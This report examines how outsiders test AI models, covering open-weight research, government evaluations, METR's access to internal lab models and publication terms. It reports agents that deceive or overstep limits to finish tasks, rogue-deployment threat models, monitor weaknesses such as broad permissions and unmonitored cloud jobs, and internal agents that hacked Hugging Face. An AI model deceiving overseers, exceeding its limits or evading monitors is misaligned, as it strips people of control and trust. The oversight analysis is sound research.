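The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights without the data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. Researchers can therefore study the internals of such a model, but they often can't trace what they find to the training that produced it.

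Large models are also expensive to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of specialised memory. They address this with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets many people study open models by sharing one loaded copy. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and the software converts it into instructions for reading or changing particular activations. NDIF carries these out while the model runs and returns the values the researcher asked for.

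NDIF resembles the restricted interface that Casper and colleagues want closed developers to build. It shows that outsiders can study a model's internals in detail without having a copy of the model. But the weights of NDIF's models are already public, so it can return raw activations that a closed developer might want to withhold.

### How much research relies on open weights

In Dong's sample, 53.6% of the papers published since 2023 used at least one open-weight model, 47.8% used a closed model from one of the three main providers, and many used both. These papers cover language processing in general, and much of that work needs only a model's answers.

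Research on a model's internals depends far more on open weights than research on its behaviour does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone can miss a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals. They also doubt whether current interpretability methods are good enough to detect such a model.

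The models in these studies are often old or small. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on a general knowledge test, although much better open models existed. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews studies of how models represent syntax. Google's BERT, released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results it covers, and four early models account for 62%. Dong and colleagues found that 44% of the mentions of open models whose size was known were of models with seven or eight billion weights.

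Evaluations that need only a model's answers also lag behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in applied fields with the best one publicly available at the time. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is more than the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI reports between the best open and closed models since January 2026. Closed weights can't explain that lag, because anyone with an account could have tested a newer model. Cost, habit and slow publication are more likely causes.

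### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

A government institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, a set it had committed to in advance. To check its set-up, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability *p* that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability, *θ*, and the task's difficulty, *δ*:

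*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

The function σ turns the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability of success, which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI then converted ability into points, with every 400 points representing a tenfold increase in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on any given task.

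DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 performing on par with US models released about two months earlier, while CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI might have been able to discover this with an ordinary account. But by running the weights itself, it kept its private questions away from DeepSeek and did not have to worry about losing access.

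CAISI used the same approach for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. It downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face and published its findings on 17 July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and roughly matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

The comparison with US models required more cooperation. CAISI tested the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their separate safety filters disabled. The public can't get those versions, so the developers must have agreed to provide them.

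Self-hosting also has limits. CAISI had to infer which number format Z.ai uses to serve GLM-5.2, and it warned that Z.ai's own service might behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards. Testers can learn little from downloaded weights about the filters and monitoring a company adds for its customers.

Testers can do less when they can't get a model's weights, as happened with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

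### How far open models trail closed ones

Recent estimates put open models months behind the frontier. If the gap were years, research on open models would reveal little about the systems that worry people most. The table draws on CAISI's assessments, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mozilla's report, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

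| Source and date | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on a general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
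| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 93 days |

DeepSeek V4 shows how much the choice of tests matters, and the shorter estimates may partly reflect benchmarks that suit open models. All the estimates compare public releases, but Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best model inside a lab is probably longer.

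The best open models are currently Chinese. By Raschka's measure, the leading US open model, Amazon Ergo, is 177 days behind. An organisation that can't use Chinese models would have to study a model about three months older.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on developers' decisions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its controls, to prevent misuse rather than theft. A longer delay, or a decision not to publish, would have kept outsiders from work such as Epoch AI's October study, in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

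### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

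Findings about open models' safeguards apply especially poorly to closed models. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and several US models the same requests, this time with the US models' public safeguards switched on. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. It withstood more automated hijacking attempts than the other open models CAISI tested, but fewer than the closed US models. Developers of closed models can also add filters, watch for misuse and ban users. A researcher who gets past an open model's refusals has therefore tested only one of the protections a closed model has.

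The best available evidence on internal mechanisms comes from comparing open models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tested whether researchers can use a circuit found in one model to locate its counterpart in another. A circuit is a set of a model's components that together carry out a particular task. The method worked better than chance in several cases, but less well when the models differed greatly in size or came from less compatible families. Transferring a circuit from a large model to a small one was often easier than the reverse.

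That last result is awkward for independent research, because outsiders who study a small open model to learn about a large closed one are working in the harder direction. They also can't check their conclusions without access to the closed model's internals.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether one model can use another's internal state. The experiments used open models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Two common measures of similarity were misleading in the middle layers, where a few very large activations reversed the expected ranking of trained and untrained models. The researchers switched to a different measure only after seeing this problem. They had no access to the internals of frontier models and leave open whether their findings apply to those models.

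Some evidence, however, suggests that findings from one model can apply to others. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) collects studies in which models of different sizes and designs represent information in similar ways, and in which changes that work on one model also work on others. It proposes that developers publish small counterparts of their closed models for outsiders to study. A counterpart from the same developer would probably be a better guide than an unrelated open model, though researchers would still have to generalise from small to large.

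Results about methods are the safest to generalise from open-weight models to closed ones. The fine-tuning results from Che and colleagues are a good reason to run the same test on a closed model, but they can't show how much hidden knowledge a particular version of Claude or GPT contains.

### Research through ordinary accounts

Independent researchers can also study closed models as paying customers. This lets them test the models people actually use, but a provider may change a model without notice, and its filters may block legitimate work. An ordinary account doesn't give access to models that developers release only to vetted users.

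Terms of service are a further problem, because safety testers often need to provoke behaviour that the terms forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of lawsuits and account suspensions was discouraging good-faith research. They asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

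Later measures partly address this. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as they meet certain conditions. Anthropic grants vetted organisations exemptions from its filters, and OpenAI takes applications for early access.

These arrangements mainly help researchers whom a developer has accepted, but Longpre and colleagues wanted protection that did not depend on the developer's choice. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a company that admits experts only in the subjects it considers urgent may exclude someone who would have found a problem nobody expected.

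METR and SecureBio both received model versions with fewer safeguards in 2026, so Dong and colleagues were too sweeping when they wrote in November of that year that access to unfiltered models "remains limited to large corporations". Their claim is closer to the truth for university researchers with ordinary accounts.

### Whether open weights make up for closed access

Open weights are the better choice for many scientific questions, even for researchers who could get access to a closed lab. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or studying their internals, because outsiders know too little about what they are testing. A researcher studying how language models store facts, or whether a method for erasing knowledge works, has little need to use Claude in particular.

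Release decisions, however, concern particular models. Anthropic found an unspoken suspicion of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders could look for the same thing in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they could not check Anthropic's result. They also could not check a developer's claims about its filters or about how its training affected a model. Studying an open model with equal test scores would not replace any of these checks.

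The volume of research on open models can also make closed models seem better examined than they are. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the specific models tested. Readers who see many such papers may assume the findings apply to the latest closed systems, although the models tested were often well behind them.

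Researchers already relied on open weights before the security measures of 2025 and 2026. Work on syntax in language models grew quickly after BERT's release and peaked in 2022. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attributed the difficulty of studying large models to a lack of computing power and to the secrecy of commercial models, whose interfaces did not expose activations or gradients. The later measures removed little of the access these researchers had, apart from the token probabilities that OpenAI and Google restricted.

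Fear of theft may still have contributed to the original secrecy. It is an obvious reason to withhold weights but a weaker reason to keep outsiders from studying activations through a controlled interface. The public record doesn't show whether fear of theft mattered more than competition or the lack of an agreed design for such an interface.

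## Outside testing of models used only inside the labs

Outsiders can download an open-weight model once its developer publishes it, and they usually get access to a closed model shortly before its release. The developer's own staff can start using a model much earlier. They may have it write code, run experiments or help build its successor before the public knows the model exists.

### Why tests before release can come too late

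METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release is inadequate for AI. It gives crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples of this approach, which suits products that mainly endanger the people who buy them. A very capable AI model can do harm before it has any customers, and a test in the last week before launch comes too late to prevent that. By then, thieves could have taken its weights, or the model could have sabotaged research or copied itself to an outside computer.

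Developers rarely announce when they start using a model internally. According to the entry for OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after "broad internal deployment". xAI and Z.ai reported that their outside tests finished before that stage. The survey gives no start date for GPT-5's internal use, so the overlap could have lasted days or months.

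OpenAI staff had access to Astra at least three weeks before the public did. OpenAI had paused some of its internal work on the model by 7 August 2026, and it released Astra in September.

Some models are never released to the public, so outside tests scheduled around a launch would miss them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal cyber test. OpenAI (2026) first described one of them as a "pre-release model". A week later, the company clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

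Outside testers can also assess a company at regular intervals and examine its most capable models, whatever its release plans. METR first tried this with several companies in early 2026.

### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.

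METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. The table summarises the evidence and findings in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own; eight open-ended challenges; company information about internal use | Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. |
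| Motive: would they attempt harm? | Incidents from public and private reports; cheating in METR's own tests; companies' training incentives and experiments | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
| Opportunity: could they succeed? | Four benchmarks run without written reasoning; information about model design and monitoring; a test of monitors inside Anthropic | The models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool them. |

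METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop in the following months.

METR reported that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. It could make this claim because it had information about the models' architecture, which developers usually keep secret. A tester limited to queries could have seen that a model did worse without written reasoning, but would have had trouble establishing that the model's design made hidden reasoning of that length impossible.

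The test of Anthropic's monitors also required unusual access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside the company, acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, he disabled or fooled the monitors he faced. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) lists some of the weaknesses Rein found, including overly broad permissions and cloud jobs that the monitors did not cover.

Rein had an important advantage over a real model, because nobody monitored his notes and brainstorming. METR believes the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read those too, so it thought models at the time would find it very hard to do what he had done.

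### What METR could not publish or check

After its tests, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft one week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

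METR stated that the report noted every redaction by the companies that was important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. Readers have to trust its judgement that those details would not have changed the conclusions.

The companies could also leave the pilot unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their private information. This may have made them more willing to join, but it weakens the report as a check on the industry. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether another company dropped out.

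METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so in the executive summary it assessed them as a group. This is of limited use to someone who wants to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

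The evidence on monitoring was also uneven. Rein's exercise covered only some of Anthropic's systems, and an Anthropic employee had initiated it separately from the pilot. METR describes no comparable test inside the other three companies at that time, so it relied more on their own accounts of their monitoring.

A later exercise at OpenAI showed that this gap was significant. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the work on 22 October 2026.

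METR did not publish the Frontier Risk Report until 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview during those nine weeks.

### The investigation after OpenAI's July incident

Outsiders also gained access to records of OpenAI's internal prototype, but only after it had caused serious trouble. On 29 July, eight days after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms under which they worked.

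OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They received about 285 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing an attack but may leave out agents that behaved differently.

The investigators raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By the last visit, they had about 1,300 records with raw chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board that the agents had used to coordinate. They estimated that the agents in the 1,300 records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Both return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly, so the original two days alone would have produced a much weaker investigation.

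Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke to the team in some depth. The company raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. When Sol's cyber filters interfered with the analysis, OpenAI provided a version without them.

However, the investigators could not query the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the prototype had done, but could not rerun it under different conditions to find out why. They also had to rely heavily on Sol to analyse the records, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

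The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the attack and the agents' behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's account described related activity before and after those dates. An outsider would have needed answers to several of the excluded questions to know whether OpenAI's internal models were under control.

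OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, citing intellectual property, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. For the same reason, it removed some details about how it had trained and used the prototype, so the public can't tell how widely OpenAI had been using it.

The investigators stood by their conclusions, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The same problem had affected the Frontier Risk Report, and it will probably persist as long as developers can choose whether to admit investigators.

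### The second round in late 2026

METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. The one later exercise it lists ran from August to October, which matches the dates of an assessment that covered only Anthropic, but in greater depth.

METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It takes no payment for such work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in and gave it internal data over about 11 weeks. The data covered released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

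METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the effect on less predictable work is uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

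METR had also reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments, with varying levels of access:

- **October 2025:** Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered internal as well as external use, but both models were already public.
- **May 2026:** In its critical review of the February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing of a survey on model use that Anthropic had cited as evidence.
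- **20 October 2026:** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.
- **5 November 2026:** METR saw a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. However, METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

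The last review shows that an outsider with privileged access could still publicly disagree with the company. But it appeared 16 weeks after the date it assessed, a long delay for a warning about models already in use.

Anthropic intends to make this kind of access more regular. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. The announcement came near the end of METR's 11-week assessment, so the limits on that assessment may not apply to later work.

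### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require developers to let third parties test their models.

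New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the state amended it to closely follow California's SB 53, including on internal use. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it requires disclosure but not outside testing.

The EU Code of Practice commits its signatories to outside evaluation, with some exemptions, but it supports duties under the AI Act that apply to models on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Signatories must consider risks throughout a model's development, but they can complete the outside evaluation shortly before release, after staff have used the model. The requirement would probably not cover a prototype that never goes on the market,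 such as the one in the Hugging Face incident.

None of the three therefore guarantees that an outsider can test a model before a company uses it internally. Some companies have gone further voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### What this access suggests about theft protection

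In early 2026, four companies let METR use their best internal models, after Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 controls and OpenAI had reportedly restricted staff access. Internal models are among the labs' most closely guarded assets, so they should be the hardest to reach if theft protection generally kept outsiders away. METR noted that the pilot gave it more direct access to private information than earlier outside evaluations had. Anthropic let METR see still more of its data in the autumn, a few months after reducing its own staff's standing access to sensitive systems.

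This is good evidence that strict security and deep outside access can coexist. It is weaker evidence that security makes companies more willing to grant access, because public pressure and the growing use of AI agents could also explain the change.

The labs also gave this access to very few people. METR took part in every completed exercise described here, and Redwood joined two of them. METR had the staff and money to meet demanding conditions. It published its approach to protecting confidential information on 17 February 2026, the day after the four-company assessment period began.

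In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The incidents give developers reason to worry about outside testers' security, but Anthropic and OpenAI continued to work with METR.

Secrecy had a clearer effect on publication. In METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic withheld evidence from the public that it had already shown to METR. OpenAI let investigators read more than a thousand full records but restricted what they could quote. Both companies wanted to keep valuable information from competitors, a motive closer to commercial confidentiality than to protection against theft. As a result, other researchers could not check the reasoning of the outside experts who had examined the evidence.

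OpenAI's locked prototype is the main exception, because the restriction stopped the investigators from running it at all. OpenAI may have wanted to contain a dangerous system, protect a valuable one, or both. It gave no specific reason, and the ban also applied to its own researchers, so the case doesn't show that theft protection was meant to keep outsiders out.

Theft protection may still have limited how deeply METR could examine the models. In its accounts of this work, METR describes raw reasoning, private data and interviews, but doesn't mention examining a model's weights or activations. Lorica also points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the autumn assessment. Neither Anthropic nor METR has publicly explained those limits.

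## What testers are allowed to publish

The public learns about outside tests mainly from the testers' own reports and the developer's system card, and the developer has a say over both. It influences the testers' reports mainly through a non-disclosure agreement, which defines what is confidential and can require testers to get the developer's approval before publishing.

The earliest testers had almost no right to publish. METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude in informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the labs, and it did not want people to think it had audited either model. Labs therefore tightly controlled publication before the security measures of 2025 and 2026.

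### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with pre-release testers. It calls them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. The excerpts use different names for the parties, which suggests they come from more than one agreement.

The publication clause lets testers use whatever they create or discover during the job for research, teaching and academic papers. The use must not be commercial or reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. Testers must also submit the work for OpenAI's written approval before they publish or disclose it. The wording allows for contracts in which OpenAI owns the tester's work and licenses these rights back.

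In this clause, confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work product from using them. A benchmark score and a conclusion that the model is dangerous would both be confidential. A model counts as unreleased if the general public doesn't have it on the date the tester proposes to publish. Once a model launches, results on the released version are no longer confidential under this definition, but the requirement for written approval does not end at launch.

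The definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models. An early checkpoint remains unreleased if only a later one goes on sale, and a helpful-only version may never reach the public. Testers often work with these versions. A model available only to selected customers would presumably count as unreleased too.

The confidentiality clause is broader. It covers anything testers learn through the job about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, suppliers, technology or research. It also covers all of the testers' work product, whether or not the model is public, and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by this clause could not publish its contract so that readers could judge its independence. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that someone else was free to share. Testers may use the rest only for their work for OpenAI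 and must take reasonable steps to prevent leaks.

Under the last excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers can publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version generally available to the public. They need OpenAI's written approval to publish results from other versions. They can also disclose what they developed independently or what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit a legally required disclosure.

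Suppose a researcher under these exceptions found in November 2025 that an early checkpoint deceived its users, and OpenAI released a better-behaved version a month later. The researcher could freely publish tests of the released version, but would need OpenAI's approval to describe the checkpoint before November 2027. Even then, OpenAI might argue that some details were trade secrets. By then the finding would be little help to anyone deciding whether to trust the company's current model.

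None of the excerpts sets a deadline for OpenAI's review or limits its grounds for refusing publication. OpenAI describes the review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the publication clause gives the company a general power to approve what testers publish.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need no approval to publish tests they run independently on a released model. Testers can therefore publish without approval if they repeat their earlier work on the public version, though this takes time and money. They can't reproduce findings that depend on raw reasoning or a helpful-only version this way, because ordinary customers can't get either.

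### Terms at other developers

No other major developer has published comparable contract excerpts. The table relies on the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which combines companies' answers with public documents.

| Developer | Testers' own reports | The developer's account of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approval needed for work done before release, but not for independent tests of the released model | Testers check OpenAI's summary for accuracy; OpenAI has the final say on the system card |
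| Anthropic | Allowed after company review and possible redaction | Company writes its own summary |
| Google DeepMind | No publication terms given | Company staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports; testers unnamed |
| xAI | Allowed after company review and possible redaction | Testers unnamed |
| Meta | No terms given | No account given |

Google DeepMind's process may give outside testers the least control over how their findings are presented. The testers choose their own methods, but then give their analyses and raw data to Google's staff, who judge how serious the results are. Without a separate report from the testers, readers can't tell whether the testers would have judged the results differently.

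xAI's stated terms are similar to Anthropic's, but it named no testers, so outsiders can't check whether any of them has used the right to publish. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported the most permissive terms in the survey. Its evaluators can publish without approval once a model is out. However, the tester it named belongs to a Chinese government ministry, so its experience may not tell a private evaluator much.

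Anthropic's practice is easier to judge because METR has published several reviews of its risk reports. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of the October 2025 sabotage report, so it could tell readers that the redactions were accurately marked and that Anthropic's public reasons justified them on balance. Anthropic released the review with its own report, although the report's team did not endorse every criticism. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the team preferred to publish promptly rather than wait for agreement.

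In 2026 METR also began to show how a developer's text changed during a review. METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and a revision from 3 March. It recommended the earlier review because that one covered the report as METR had first received it. METR did the same in May with its review of Anthropic's February risk report. If METR had published only the later reviews, readers might not have learned about weaknesses that Anthropic fixed after METR pointed them out.

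METR openly criticized the Opus 4.6 report in its review. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but it found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident in that conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### METR's notes on independence

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 opens with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. METR said that no other report then on its website had needed approval. Its later reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol include similar notes.

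In each case METR attributed the requirement to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared. This suggests that the more testers learn from a developer, the more of their work they need its permission to publish. The requirement may also be connected to tighter secrecy inside OpenAI, which the press described about a month before the GPT-5 report came out, but METR's explanation is more direct.

Footnotes to the two later reports describe the review. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's staff would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, main points or tone because of the review. It could also freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

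However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat either evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An informal understanding gives a tester little protection in a serious dispute.

The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a conclusion of the kind OpenAI could have blocked. METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's models might be able to complete by April 2026. It assumed that the company's internal models were 60 days ahead of its public ones, and reached a pessimistic estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes. OpenAI then shared information that made METR more confident in an upper limit of 20 hours, but that information is confidential, so readers can't see all of the evidence for the limit.

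METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published a summary of these assurances and acknowledged that it had not verified them, so readers could see which parts of the argument depended on OpenAI's word.

### METR's own rules

METR limits its financial dependence on the companies it assesses. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free model access. It discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove. METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to turn down paid work. A smaller organisation that needs a developer's fees may find it harder to reject restrictive terms.

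In its reports on larger projects in 2026, METR also states near the top whether companies removed anything important to its conclusions, which helps readers judge how much the redactions matter.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also describes restrictions on its own staff. Employees may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab has a model close to a certain ability. Inside METR, only people working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename.

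METR warns its staff against confirming that it lacks access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have. This rule protects developers' plans, but it also makes it harder for the public to learn that a company released a model without giving METR a chance to test it. When METR says nothing about a model, the public can therefore infer little about whether METR tested it.

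These precautions overlap with theft protection. METR restricts logins to approved devices, separates sensitive projects and keeps records of slips and near misses.

### Whether developers have removed or softened findings

None of these accounts describes a developer blocking a pre-release test report or reversing its conclusion. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 among those published after OpenAI reviewed them. There is also little sign of long delays. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after sending OpenAI a draft.

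The published reports show that testers can criticise developers, but not how often developers have refused permission to publish. OpenAI's confidentiality clause covers both the tester's work and the terms of the contract, so a tester whose report OpenAI had rejected might not be able to say so. A lack of complaints from testers would therefore be only weak evidence that no report has been blocked.

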